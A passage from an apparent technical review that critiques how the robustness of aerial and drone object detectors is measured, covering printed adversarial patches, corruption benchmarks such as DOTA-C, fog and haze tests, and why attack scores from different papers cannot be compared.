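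*ARMOR* also includes a test with printed patches on car roofs. Average confidence fell from 0.83 without a patch to 0.01 with one for the undefended detector, from 0.96 to 0.38 for the fine-tuned one and from 0.92 to 0.75 for ARMOR. The figures without a patch are identical to those from the 63 digital test images, so they probably come from those images rather than from the same cars filmed without patches on the same day. Neither this test nor the physical test by Du and colleagues includes a printed random patch, so the results show that printed patches work but not how much of the effect any sheet of paper on the roof would have had.

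### Counting the clean output as 100%

In the patch half of their benchmark (the other half covers natural noise), Mei and colleagues tested 20 detectors against four patch methods, two that put the patch on the target and two that put it outside. In the digital tests, they scored each detector against its own detections on the clean images rather than against the labels, so every detector starts with an AP of 100%. As with the success rates of Chow and colleagues, the attacker gets no credit for objects that the detector would have missed anyway. The drawback is that the score leaves those objects out.

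Suppose a test set has 100 labelled vehicles. Detector A finds 50 of them on clean images and detector B finds 90. Neither reports any false boxes, so AP is the share of vehicles found. Patches then hide 10 of the vehicles A found and 27 of those B found.

| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AP against the labels, clean images | 50 | 90 |
| AP against the labels, under attack | 40 | 63 |
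| AP against the detector's own clean output, under attack | 80 | 70 |

A looks more robust than B when each detector is scored against its own clean output, although B finds 23 more vehicles under attack. The vehicles that A missed before the attack are probably mostly small ones, which detectors find hardest, so this scoring removes many of the small objects from the test. The score equals the retention in this example, but retention normally appears beside the clean AP, which would show that A missed half the vehicles. The score alone doesn't show this, because it starts at 100% for every detector.

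When the detector's output on the clean images serves as the reference, its false boxes count as correct, so a patch that removes one lowers the score. A real car that the detector finds only on the attacked image counts as a false alarm. Du and colleagues also used the detector's clean output as the reference, but they removed the false boxes by hand. Their reference still leaves out every car the detector missed on the clean images.

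### Eighteen model aircraft

Mei and colleagues also ran physical tests on 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale, at which a 38-metre airliner is 9.5 centimetres long. They printed the patches and recorded each detector's average confidence across the 18 aircraft. They counted an aircraft as undetected if the confidence was below 0.2, which they considered a cautious limit because they put the usual confidence threshold at about 0.45.

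The undetected model aircraft seem to enter the average as zeros. The lowest non-zero average for one method is 0.011, which over 18 models adds up to about 0.2, the confidence of one aircraft just at the limit. The average therefore mixes the number of aircraft found with the confidence in each. An average of 0.25 could mean that the detector found five aircraft at 0.9 and missed the rest, or that it gave all 18 a confidence of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.45, an operator would see five aircraft in the first case and none in the second.

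These are the averages for three of the detectors, each attacked with patches computed on that same detector. Mei and colleagues tested the APPA method both on and outside the target. The contextual background attack (CBA) alters the area around the aircraft.

| Detector | No patch | Older method, on target | APPA, on target | APPA, outside target | CBA, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.179 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
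| ATSS | 0.710 | 0.505 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.074 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

In the physical tests, moving the APPA patch off the aircraft removes most of its effect, yet CBA, which also leaves the aircraft uncovered, is the strongest attack of all. "Outside the target" is therefore too vague a description of a test. The gap between the two attacks did not appear in the digital tests, where the four methods had similar effects on most detectors. But the digital and physical tests of CBA differ in patch placement as well as printing. The patches lie next to the aircraft in the digital test and form the background in the physical one.

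The detectors' ranking depends on the attack method too. Mei and colleagues ranked the detectors under patches computed on each detector itself, and a different one came first under each method: Swin Transformer under the older method, Cascade R-CNN under APPA with the patch on the target, Faster R-CNN under APPA with the patch outside it, and VarifocalNet under CBA.

VarifocalNet's first place is doubtful. Its average was 0.438 under the CBA patch computed on VarifocalNet itself, but 0.000 under the one computed on YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5. As with faint pixel changes, this means the white-box attack was too weak. The choice of stand-in also matters, because a tester who had computed the CBA patch only on YOLOv2 would have measured an average of 0.728 and found VarifocalNet fairly robust.

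### Shared test-beds for patches

A simulator can remove some of the differences between tests. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that no two outdoor tests can have the same light, shadows and viewing angle, and that these differences alone can change what a detector finds. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to render the same scenes with clean objects, with random noise on the objects and with each attack's pattern, while keeping the weather, the sun's position and the camera's distance and angle the same. They ran more than 8,000 evaluations with 23 attacks and 48 detectors.

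They report mAP, mean average recall (mAR) and an attack success rate, which is 1 minus the retention. They favour mAR for physical attacks. Recall suits attacks that hide objects, but it does not penalise false alarms.

A patch attack's success rate needs to be compared with that of a random-noise patch. Calculated from the mAP figures for pasted roof patches in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer*, the success rate is 89% for the optimised patch and 64% for the random one. Without the second figure, a reader would attribute the whole 89% to the attacker's pattern.

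*PADetBench* does not settle the question for aerial detectors, because its attacks target vehicles, people and traffic signs and its simulator was built for driving. Lian and colleagues also load the patterns directly into the simulator, so their tests leave out whatever a pattern loses in printing. The approach would still suit aerial work, since a tester could render the same car park with roof patches, strips and random controls at several ground resolutions. These renders would separate the effects of colour, light and placement, which the tests on the three real cars could not do.

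In 2025, Zheng and colleagues published a unified evaluation of patch defences for object detectors in general. According to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer*, they concluded that how accurately a defence locates patches does not reliably indicate how well it protects the detector, and that testers should also report AP and the attack success rate for the objects. In one *ARMOR* example, PAD, a defence that finds and masks patches, located only one of two patches in a side-street image. The detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had masked.

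## Corruption benchmarks: weather, blur, noise and compression

A corruption benchmark scores a detector on a fixed list of image defects instead of on attacks. The list usually comes from ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to test image classifiers. Because the tester does not search for the worst case, a badly chosen step size cannot inflate the score. The tester still decides which defects to include, how strong to make them and how to average the results, and choices that suit ImageNet photographs do not always suit aerial images.

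### The recipe and its two averages

The 19 corruptions that DOTA-C takes from ImageNet-C fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness, spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression, saturation |

If AP(c, s) is the score under corruption c at severity s, N_c the number of corruptions and N_s the number of severities, mPC and rPC are

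mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s AP(c, s)

rPC = mPC / AP(clean)

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) introduced mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC) for ground-level images, using 15 corruptions. Its public leaderboard ranks detectors by mPC, but every entry must also include the clean score and rPC. These help show whether a higher mPC comes from better accuracy in general or from better handling of damaged images.

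Both averages give each corruption the same weight, even when several of them test nearly the same thing. RoI Transformer scores 19.8 under Gaussian noise, 20.2 under shot noise and 17.8 under impulse noise, so the average probably counts one weakness three times.

### DOTA-C, corruption by corruption

He and colleagues trained eleven detectors on clean images only. The detectors' AP50 on clean images ranges from 68 to 77, and their mPC from 37 to 46. The table shows AP50 averaged over the five severities for a few corruptions. ReDet is a two-stage detector designed so that its features rotate with the object, and Rotated RetinaNet is a one-stage detector.

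| Detector | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoI Transformer, ResNet50 | 76.1 | 19.8 | 41.1 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| RoI Transformer, ConvNeXt-T | 75.0 | 33.3 | 47.8 | 63.5 | 58.5 |
| ReDet | 76.7 | 24.7 | 50.3 | 63.1 | 52.4 |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 68.4 | 20.0 | 40.5 | 47.9 | 46.4 |

The preprint covers eight of the detectors. All eight scored lowest under zoom blur (14.0 to 18.1) and highest under changed brightness (59.4 to 70.5). Noise was the most damaging group of corruptions, with the detectors keeping 27% to 35% of their scores on clean images, compared with 62% to 73% under the weather and digital groups.

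A detector can lead overall because of large gains on a few corruptions. ReDet beats the ordinary RoI Transformer by 14 points in fog but by less than one point under JPEG compression, so a user who mainly has to compress images for a slow data link would gain little from switching. He et al. credit ReDet's robustness to its handling of rotation, but ReDet also has a different backbone from the other detectors, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

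Two detectors with similar averages can also have different strengths. S²A-Net, a one-stage detector, and Rotated Faster R-CNN have clean scores of 73.9 and 73.4, and their mPCs are within a point of each other. S²A-Net scores higher in fog (53.2 to 49.3) but lower under Gaussian noise (18.6 to 20.2).

### Which average, which winner

Rotated RetinaNet has the lowest mPC of the eleven detectors, 37.3, but the second-highest rPC, 54.6%. Only ReDet keeps a larger share of its clean performance, about 60%. Both measures use the same 95 scores.

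RoI Transformer scores 7.7 points higher than Rotated RetinaNet on clean images and 2.6 points higher under corruption, so it is the better choice in both conditions, at least on average. It keeps only 52.5% of its clean score under corruption, but Rotated RetinaNet's higher rPC mostly reflects its low clean score.

He and colleagues' test of training methods has a clearer pitfall. They retrained Rotated RetinaNet on randomly rotated images, which should help it detect objects that point in any direction.

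| Rotated RetinaNet | Clean AP50 | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4 | 37.3 | 54.6% |
| With random rotation | 66.4 | 36.5 | 54.9% |

rPC rose although both scores fell, as retention did for Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, so reporting only rPC could make the change look like a gain in robustness. With RoI Transformer, the same training raised both scores and rPC.

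### A copied row in the backbone table

He and colleagues also compared eight backbones inside RoI Transformer. Their table of scores for each corruption contains an error that remains in the journal version. The preprint gives identical rows of 19 scores for Swin-T and Swin-S, the two smallest of four versions of a transformer backbone. These scores average 44.3, which matches the mPC stated for Swin-S but not the 43.1 stated for Swin-T.

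The journal version has new motion-blur scores for the backbones carried over from the preprint, so the Swin-T and Swin-S rows now differ only in that column. The Swin-T row averages 44.4, but its stated mPC is 43.4. Someone probably copied the Swin-S row over the Swin-T row. The preprint's figures for each group of corruptions also support this. Swin-T's reported rPC of 34.9% under noise implies an average score of 27.0, but the four noise scores in its row average 28.5.

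The mistake makes the Swin-T scores for single corruptions unsafe to quote. It does not affect the conclusion that larger Swin backbones withstand corruption better, which rests on the stated mPCs of 43.4, 44.5, 45.1 and 47.8. However, only Swin-L, the largest version, was pretrained on a larger set of photographs, which may explain part of its lead. Enlarging the older ResNet backbone did not help. ResNet50 has an mPC of 39.9, compared with 38.8 for ResNet101 and 39.5 for ResNet152.

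### Severities made for photographs

The preprint also gives scores for individual severity levels. These are for RoI Transformer with the ResNet50 backbone. The last column is calculated from the five-level averages, so it is approximate.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43.8 | 31.8 | 15.9 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Defocus blur | 64.1 | 55.7 | 38.8 | 28.0 | 19 |
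| JPEG compression | 66.2 | 58.5 | 54.3 | 43.7 | 35 |
| Fog | 56.5 | 51.7 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 44 |
| Zoom blur | 16.6 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 15 |
| Elastic distortion | 22.0 | 9.2 | 57.7 | 53.2 | 33 |

In the noise, blur and JPEG rows, accuracy falls as severity increases. The first level of fog removes almost 20 points, and the other four remove only about 13 more. The zoom blur row is flat because the mildest level already destroys most of the detector's accuracy. Elastic distortion is hardest at level 2 and easiest at level 3, so its higher levels are not always harder.

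Elastic distortion shifts parts of the image. This matters little for image classification, but a detector that correctly follows a displaced car will draw its box away from the original label. He et al. could not move the labels to match because the DOTA organisers keep them on their server. Some of the lost AP therefore probably comes from mismatched labels rather than detector errors.

Zoom blur averages copies of the image enlarged by different amounts about its centre. If the largest copy is 10% bigger, an object 100 pixels from the centre smears over 10 pixels, and one 1,000 pixels away smears over 100. Most objects in a small photograph are close to the centre, so they smear little. He et al. blurred the large aerial images before cutting them into tiles, so many vehicles would have smeared over several times their own length.

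A drone that descends quickly could produce some zoom blur, but testers can leave it out for satellite images. Leaving it out raises RoI Transformer's mPC from 39.9 to 41.3 and Rotated RetinaNet's from 37.3 to 38.6. The gap between the two detectors hardly changes, so zoom blur distorts their scores more than their ranking.

Defocus blur raises a different problem because its size is fixed in pixels. A copy of the ImageNet-C code in the software library yamle uses blur radii of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels for the five severities on any image more than 64 pixels wide, and radii of 0.5 to 3 pixels on 64-pixel images. A photograph 224 pixels wide and an aerial image 4,000 pixels wide therefore receive the same blur at each severity.

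The effect of blur on a car depends on the ground resolution. The table gives the contrast remaining at the centre of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, assuming the blur spreads each pixel evenly over a disc.

| Blur radius | Car of 45 by 18 pixels (0.1 m per pixel) | Car of 10 by 4 pixels (0.45 m per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels (severity 1) | 100% | 78% |
| 6 pixels (severity 3) | 100% | 35% |
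| 10 pixels (severity 5) | 96% | 13% |

At severity 5, the larger car has blurred edges but is still clearly visible, while the smaller one is a faint smudge about 30 pixels long. In a full car park, neighbouring smudges would merge. Both images would count as "defocus blur, severity 5" in the average. A tester could instead fix the blur in metres on the ground, or match it to the optics of a particular camera, so that each severity means the same thing at every resolution.

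Noise probably affects small objects more because they have fewer pixels. The errors in neighbouring pixels partly cancel when a detector combines them, and the larger car has 810 pixels to combine, compared with 40 for the smaller one. JPEG compression discards fine detail separately in each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and a car of 10 by 4 pixels shares its few blocks with the road around it.

He and colleagues give no DOTA-C scores by object size, so their results cannot confirm any of this. Such scores would have been hard to compute on the test images because the labels are withheld. They do compare classes in the preprint, where detectors keep the most accuracy on planes and tennis courts and lose it fastest on baseball diamonds and helicopters. Tennis courts and baseball diamonds are both large, so the class scores cannot replace scores by size.

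### Real clouds on clean images

To make their cloud test set, DOTA-Cloudy, He and colleagues cut 30 cloudy images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from ten Landsat 8 satellite scenes. They used a method from research on thin-cloud removal to separate the cloud layer from the ground and add that layer to a clean DOTA image. Because the clouds are real, the test set has no severity levels, and each detector has one AP50 under cloud and one retention value.

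| Detector | AP50 under cloud | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|
| RoI Transformer, ResNet50 | 60.0 | 78.9% |
| RoI Transformer, ConvNeXt-T | 64.5 | 86.0% |
| ReDet | 66.2 | 86.3% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 55.1 | 80.6% |

The eight detectors in the preprint keep between 79% and 86% of their clean scores. ReDet and the ConvNeXt-T version of RoI Transformer stand out in both tests.

The scale of the clouds is doubtful, though. Landsat's colour pixels are 30 metres across, so a cropped image spans about 31 kilometres, while a DOTA tile with the same number of pixels, at 0.81 metres per pixel, spans about 830 metres. Overlaying the clouds on the tile shrinks a city-wide cloud field to the size of a harbour. In a real image of the harbour, one cloud would more often cover everything or nothing. The method also suits thin cloud, through which some of the ground still shows, so the high retention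 applies to patchy, thin cloud. Solid cloud would hide the objects from any detector that relies on visible light.

### Why DOTA-NN has different leaders

Mei and colleagues built DOTA-NN from the same image source, with seven natural disturbances at five levels: Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper and random noise, fog, rain and snow. Two-stage detectors tend to score higher under corruption in DOTA-C, but in DOTA-NN two one-stage detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv3, take the first two places under all seven disturbances. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, whose rotated-box versions appear in DOTA-C, do not reach the top five under any disturbance.

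Much of the DOTA-NN ranking repeats the ranking on clean images. YOLOv5, YOLOv3, Swin Transformer, Cascade R-CNN and FoveaBox are the top five on clean images, and they keep that order under Poisson noise and snow. Under rain, only fifth place changes. A detector that starts far ahead can lose many points and still rank first, so these rankings do not show which detector loses the least accuracy. Fog and salt-and-pepper noise do change the order, moving SSD, an old detector outside the clean top five, into fourth place.

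The studies also test different corruptions. Four of the seven in DOTA-NN are noise, and none is blur or compression. DOTA-C's average includes 15 corruptions other than noise. *Robustness of YOLO models for object detection in remote sensing images* (2025) tests seven YOLO models against four distortions of the kind that arise during image capture, transmission or compression. Even if all three studies had tested the same detectors in the same way, they would probably have ranked them differently.

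### Video from drones

DOTA-C applies corruptions one at a time, but a drone flying in rain may also have a noisy sensor and an out-of-focus lens. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested such combinations in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*. Their benchmark, UAV-C, applies 18 corruptions, most at three severities, to 193 drone videos. It tests tracking rather than detection. The tracker receives the target's box in the first frame and follows that one object, so it never has to detect or classify objects itself.

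The score is the success rate, the share of frames in which the overlap between the tracker's box and the true box exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. The best of the 12 trackers, OSTrack, fell from 69.3 on clean videos to 56.0 across all corruptions. Zoom blur was again the worst corruption, cutting success by 68% on average. Liu and colleagues made the blur zoom smoothly in and out through the video.

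| Corruption | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rain | 3.3% |
| Defocus blur | 13.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.3% |
| Rain and defocus blur | 19.1% |
| Defocus blur and Gaussian noise | 36.3% |
| Rain and Gaussian noise | 39.1% |
| All three | 51.3% |

Rain alone barely reduces tracking success. If the effects of rain and noise simply multiplied, together they would cut success by about 23%, but the measured drop is 39%. For all three corruptions, the same calculation predicts a 34% drop, but the measured drop is 51%. Benchmarks that test one corruption at a time may therefore underestimate the effect of several at once, at least for trackers. The size of the gap may not carry over to detectors.

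### Fog at measured strengths

Test fog usually comes from a formula for how light scatters in air:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the clear pixel, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. Fog multiplies the contrast between a car and the road by t. For a satellite camera pointing straight down, d is nearly the same for every object, so uniform fog lowers all contrasts about equally. For a drone camera pointing at an angle, distant objects fade first, and these are also the smallest in the image. The fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance, but Liu and colleagues used a version that does.

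*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) varies β in ten steps. The cameras look up at drones from the ground, so the results do not transfer directly to overhead images, but few studies show in such detail how a detector fails as fog thickens. The table gives AP50:95 for two copies of YOLOv5m, one trained on clear images and one on an even mix of clear and foggy images.

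| Fog density β | Trained on clear images | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

For the detector trained on clear images, about a third of the total performance drop occurs at the lightest fog level and 70% by the third. A test with only clear images and dense fog would not show this early drop, and neither would an average over the ten levels. The detector fails by missing drones, while the boxes it still predicts stay accurate, with a mean IoU of about 0.75 at every density.

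Fog training looks very effective here, but the training and test fog used the same formula and the same ten densities. The gain could well be smaller in real fog, just as adversarial training helps most against the attack used in training.

The density figures are also only loosely tied to real fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues had no distance measurements, so they made the fog thickest at the centre of the image, where the camera operator usually keeps the drone. When they spread the same fog evenly as a check, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.492 instead of 0.373 at the lightest level, and 0.114 instead of 0.022, about five times as high, at the densest.

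They expected detection of small drones, those under 50 pixels across, to degrade most, and conclude that the results do not support this. That holds for the clear-trained detector, which lost 96.0% of its score on small drones and 97.5% on large ones, but it had hardly any score left at any size. The fog-trained detector kept enough accuracy for a comparison, and it lost 86.8% on small drones, 84.6% on medium ones and 76.9% on large ones. Those figures support the expectation, although the small group is the least well sampled.

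Photographs taken in real haze avoid the problems of simulating it with a formula. *HazyDet* (2024) contains 383,000 labelled objects seen from drones, some in natural haze and some in clear images with haze added by computer. The paper's detector, DeCoDet, scores 1.5 points of mAP higher than the closest competitor on the real hazy images. Photographs taken in natural haze seldom have a matching clear image, so testers can compute AP on them but usually can't compute the share of clean accuracy that a detector keeps.

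*A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022) pairs real hazy images, taken from the air and from the ground, with haze-free images, and includes measurements of haze density taken on site. Testers can therefore plot a detector's score against measured haze density instead of a severity level from 1 to 5. Collecting such data takes far more work than applying a formula to an existing dataset.

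### Corruption scores and attacks

A detector that scores well on corruption benchmarks may still be vulnerable to adversarial attack, because the corruptions are not chosen to harm that detector as much as possible.

As a simplified example, suppose a detector's confidence in a 20 by 20 pixel vehicle were a weighted sum of the vehicle's 1,200 colour values, with every weight of the same size w. If random noise moves each value up or down by ε, most of the changes cancel, and the confidence typically moves by √1200 × wε, or about 35wε. An attacker who chooses the direction for every value can move the confidence by 1,200wε, about 35 times as much. Real detectors are not weighted sums, but they tolerate noise much better than an attack of the same strength largely because random changes cancel. The small effect of random noise in Nguyen and colleagues' survey is consistent with this explanation.

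Mei and colleagues tested scene classifiers rather than detectors. On AID, a dataset of aerial scenes, Swin-T came first under four of seven natural disturbances, including fog, rain and snow, but was not among the top five under ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, all the networks fell below 0.05% accuracy, so they could not be ranked.

ConvNeXt-T is a partial exception, because the backbone helped both in DOTA-C and under Li and colleagues' attacks on ground-level photographs. But Li and colleagues trained their detector on attacked images and He and colleagues did not, so the result does not show that the DOTA-C detector would withstand an attack.

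## Why figures from different papers cannot be set side by side

Corruption benchmarks at least fix the list of defects and how scores are averaged, but researchers who attack aerial detectors mostly choose their own images, detectors, attacks and measures. A success rate of 88% therefore applies only to the set-up that produced it and cannot be compared directly with a rate from another paper.

### Seven studies and their settings

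The table lists seven studies of attacks on aerial detectors, four of them from 2025 or 2026. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides aircraft with several small patches instead of one large one. But *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses "patch" to mean faint pixel changes confined to selected parts of each object.

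| Study | Year | Test images | Attack | Attacker has the weights | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 2021 | own footage of a side street and a car park | one roof patch, or strips beside the car | yes | loss of objectness |
| Sun and colleagues | 2023 | 2,000 images each from DIOR and DOTA-v1.0 | up to 10/255 on parts of each object | yes | mAP, recall |
| Dai | 2024 | NWPU VHR-10, DIOR | up to 6/255 | yes | mAP |
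| Yang and colleagues | 2025 | aircraft in MAR20 and RSOD | three patches covering 9% of each aircraft's box | yes and no | success rate, mAP |
| Dai and colleagues | 2026 | NWPU VHR-10, HRSC2016 | up to 20/255 | yes and no | share of mAP lost |
| *ColorFD* | 2026 | 100 DIOR images with 407 aircraft | physical attack that hides aircraft | no | success rate, AP50 |
| *ARMOR* | 2026 | mainly 63 frames from one street camera | one patch on each car's roof | yes and no | mean confidence, AP |

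No two rows match on all three of test images, attack and scores. Of the two studies that use NWPU VHR-10, one allows pixel changes of up to 6/255 and the other up to 20/255. Three studies use DIOR, but one tests 100 images of aircraft and another 2,000 images with all 20 classes. Box types also differ. Sun and colleagues describe each box by its centre, width and height, so their DOTA scores are for upright boxes and are not comparable with DOTA-C's scores for rotated ones.

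Papers also leave settings out. The next table shows what three of the studies give in their descriptions of their experiments.

| Setting | Sun and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *ARMOR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 800 by 800 pixels | 640 by 640 pixels | not given |
| IoU threshold for AP | not given | 0.45 | not given |
| Share of each object altered | about half | 9% | not given |
| Optimisation | 10 steps of 1/255 | up to 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 | not given |
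| Scores by object size | none | none | none |

Eight of the fifteen entries are missing. *ARMOR* takes most of its set-up from Du and colleagues, so a reader can look up their patch but has to assume that *ARMOR* used it unchanged.

Papers on attacks against object detectors differ in how they measure visibility and in whether they release code. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 recent attacks, seven of which have public code. Three of the 12 were designed for or tried on aerial images. One of these, LGP, measures how visible its changes are with three statistics. The other two use patches and give no measure of visibility, and only one of those two has public code.

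### DIOR-A and DOTA-A

Sun and colleagues tried to make later comparisons easier. They drew 2,000 images from DIOR's test set and 2,000 from DOTA-v1.0's validation set, and published the samples as DIOR-A and DOTA-A. They checked that each sample has nearly the same mix of classes as the set it came from.

DOTA-A comes from the validation set, probably because DOTA's organisers withhold the test labels. Sun and colleagues trained their DOTA detectors only on the training set, so DOTA-A is a fair test of them. If a developer trains on both the training and validation images, as He and colleagues did for DOTA-C, DOTA-A will contain images used in training.

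The "images" in DOTA-A must also be tiles, because DOTA-v1.0 has only 1,869 images outside its test set. Sun and colleagues cut the images into 800-pixel squares but do not report how much the squares overlap. Several tiles can come from the same airport or harbour, so the 2,000 tiles are less varied than 2,000 separate scenes would be.

The choice of sample changes the result, and not in the same direction for every detector. Under the same attack, Faster R-CNN kept 54% of its clean mAP on DIOR-A (47.8 of 88.3) and 39% on DOTA-A (26.6 of 68.7), while YOLOv4 kept 23% on DIOR-A and 31% on DOTA-A. Faster R-CNN therefore appears far more robust than YOLOv4 on DIOR-A, where the gap is 31 percentage points, but on DOTA-A the gap is only 8.

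The attack divides each object's box into a grid and alters half of the cells, rounded down. Small objects, up to 32 by 32 pixels, get one cell, those up to 64 by 64 get four, and larger ones get nine. Half of one cell rounds down to zero, so the formula, taken literally, leaves every small object unaltered. The attack code may handle this case differently, but Sun and colleagues mention no exception and report no scores by object size that would show what happened.

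### Scoring at an IoU of 0.45

The published peer-review record of the study by Yang and colleagues shows how easily a paper can misstate its scoring rule. One reviewer asked the researchers to explain abbreviations such as mAP50, and they replied that they had actually scored at an IoU of 0.45, to match APPA, an earlier patch attack on aerial images. Another reviewer noticed that one section of the draft gave an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of 0.25, while a later section gave 0.45 and 0.40. Yang and colleagues kept the second set, which they had used in the experiments.

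The published article describes these thresholds as consistent with common practice in object detection. The explanation that the values follow APPA is in the review record, where few readers will look.

The lower IoU threshold makes the attack look a little weaker than it would at 0.5, because it accepts less accurate boxes. If a box 16 pixels square shifts equally sideways and downwards, it still counts as correct after a shift of up to 2.9 pixels in each direction at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.4 pixels at 0.45. The higher confidence threshold makes the attack look stronger, because an aircraft detected with a confidence of 0.3 counts as hidden at 0.40 but as found at 0.25. Readers cannot work out which effect is larger without the detector's raw output.

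Matching APPA's threshold also brought little benefit. Yang and colleagues ran APPA themselves on their own images, so their comparison would have been valid at any threshold, as long as it was the same for both attacks. Using 0.5 would have made their mAP figures easier to relate to those in other papers.

Definitions of attack success vary even more. Winter and colleagues found that EBAD, an attack that makes detectors mislabel objects, is scored as successful when the wrongly labelled box overlaps the object at an IoU above 0.3. Another attack is scored with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that changes with the detector.

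### Two headline results, step by step

Yang and colleagues report that three small patches per aircraft hid 88.3% of the aircraft in RSOD from YOLOv5n, a small YOLO model. Sun and colleagues report that their attack lowered YOLOv4's mAP on DIOR-A from 89.5 to 20.3. These two results can be made more comparable, but not fully.

Yang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of labelled objects that the detector misses, which is 100% minus recall. Their success rate of 88.3% therefore corresponds to a recall of 11.7% under attack. Sun and colleagues report a recall of 20.2%, which corresponds to a success rate of 79.8%. After this conversion, the two success rates measure nearly the same thing and differ by 8.5 points.

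The two figures use different clean baselines. YOLOv4 found 90.0% of the objects in DIOR-A before the attack and kept 22% of that recall. Yang and colleagues' success rate includes aircraft that YOLOv5n would have missed anyway. YOLOv5n would have kept 13% of its recall if it had found 90% of the aircraft on clean images, and 11.7% if it had found them all, so the difference hardly matters here.

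**The confidence threshold.** The 11.7% figure counts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.4, and Sun and colleagues do not give a threshold for recall. The threshold could have a large effect. In a test on MAR20, the patches hid more than 93% of the aircraft from YOLOv5l but left it with an mAP of 31.8. Because AP cannot exceed the highest recall in the ranked list, the detector was probably still marking many of those aircraft with confidences below 0.4. A lower threshold would reduce the success rate, but the published figures do not show by how much.

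Results on RSOD's aircraft cover one class, while DIOR-A has 20. Results for DIOR-A's aircraft alone would narrow the difference, but the images would still come from different collections and reach the detector at different sizes. The detectors differ as well, and even two with the same name can respond differently to an attack. Winter and colleagues tested an older attack, computed on one copy of YOLOv3, on ground-level photographs. It lowered that copy's mAP from 78.7 to 1.9, but the mAP of a YOLOv3 from another software library fell only from 75.8 to 59.5.

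Papers limit their attacks in different ways. Yang and colleagues' patches can be any colour but cover 9% of the aircraft's box, while Sun and colleagues can alter about half of the box by at most 10/255. No formula converts one limit into the other, so comparing the two attacks requires running both on the same detector and images.

Results can be incomparable even when the obvious settings match. Dai's YOLOv4 and the detector tested by Sun and colleagues both scored 89.5 mAP on clean images, and both attacks used ten steps of 1/255, but mAP fell to 3.1 in Dai's test and 20.3 in Sun's. Dai's budget was smaller (6/255 compared with 10/255), which would normally make the attack weaker, but Sun and colleagues changed only about 6% of the pixels on average. The test images and classes also differed, and how much of the gap each difference explains cannot be determined from the published scores.

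### Equal budgets and unequal visibility

A pixel budget caps the largest change to any single value and ignores how many values change. Other measures take the whole image into account. Besides the L2 norm, testers use the L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels, often as a share of the image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the average squared change, MSE, on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

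A higher PSNR means a fainter change. If an attack moves every value by 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, MSE is 100 and PSNR is 28 decibels. If it moves only 6% of the values by 10, as an attack confined to objects might, MSE is 6 and PSNR is 40 decibels. Both attacks have a budget of 10/255, and a ship can look just as distorted in the second image as in the first. When an attack is confined to objects, PSNR understates the distortion an analyst sees on zooming in, because objects cover little of an aerial image and the unchanged background lowers the MSE.

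Two further measures are designed to approximate how people see differences between images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images, and identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures how differently an image-recognition network responds to the two images, and identical images score 0.

Winter and colleagues measured four attacks on ground-level photographs and found that the budget was a poor guide to how visible the changes were. The OSFD attack had the smallest maximum change, 7 brightness levels, but its LPIPS was 0.19, while EBAD with a budget of 10 had an LPIPS of 0.11. The L2 norm followed LPIPS more closely than the maximum change did. The researchers informally judged that changes with an LPIPS below 0.2 were hard to see and that those above 0.3 left visible marks. LPIPS also varied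 widely between images. The CAA attack had a mean of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so some images looked nearly clean and others clearly damaged.

The meaning of ε varies between attacks. In EBAD it limits the total change, while in CAA it limits the change at each step, so the total can be larger. OSFD with ε set to 5 produced a maximum change of 7. Readers who match two attacks by their published ε may therefore be comparing attacks with different budgets.

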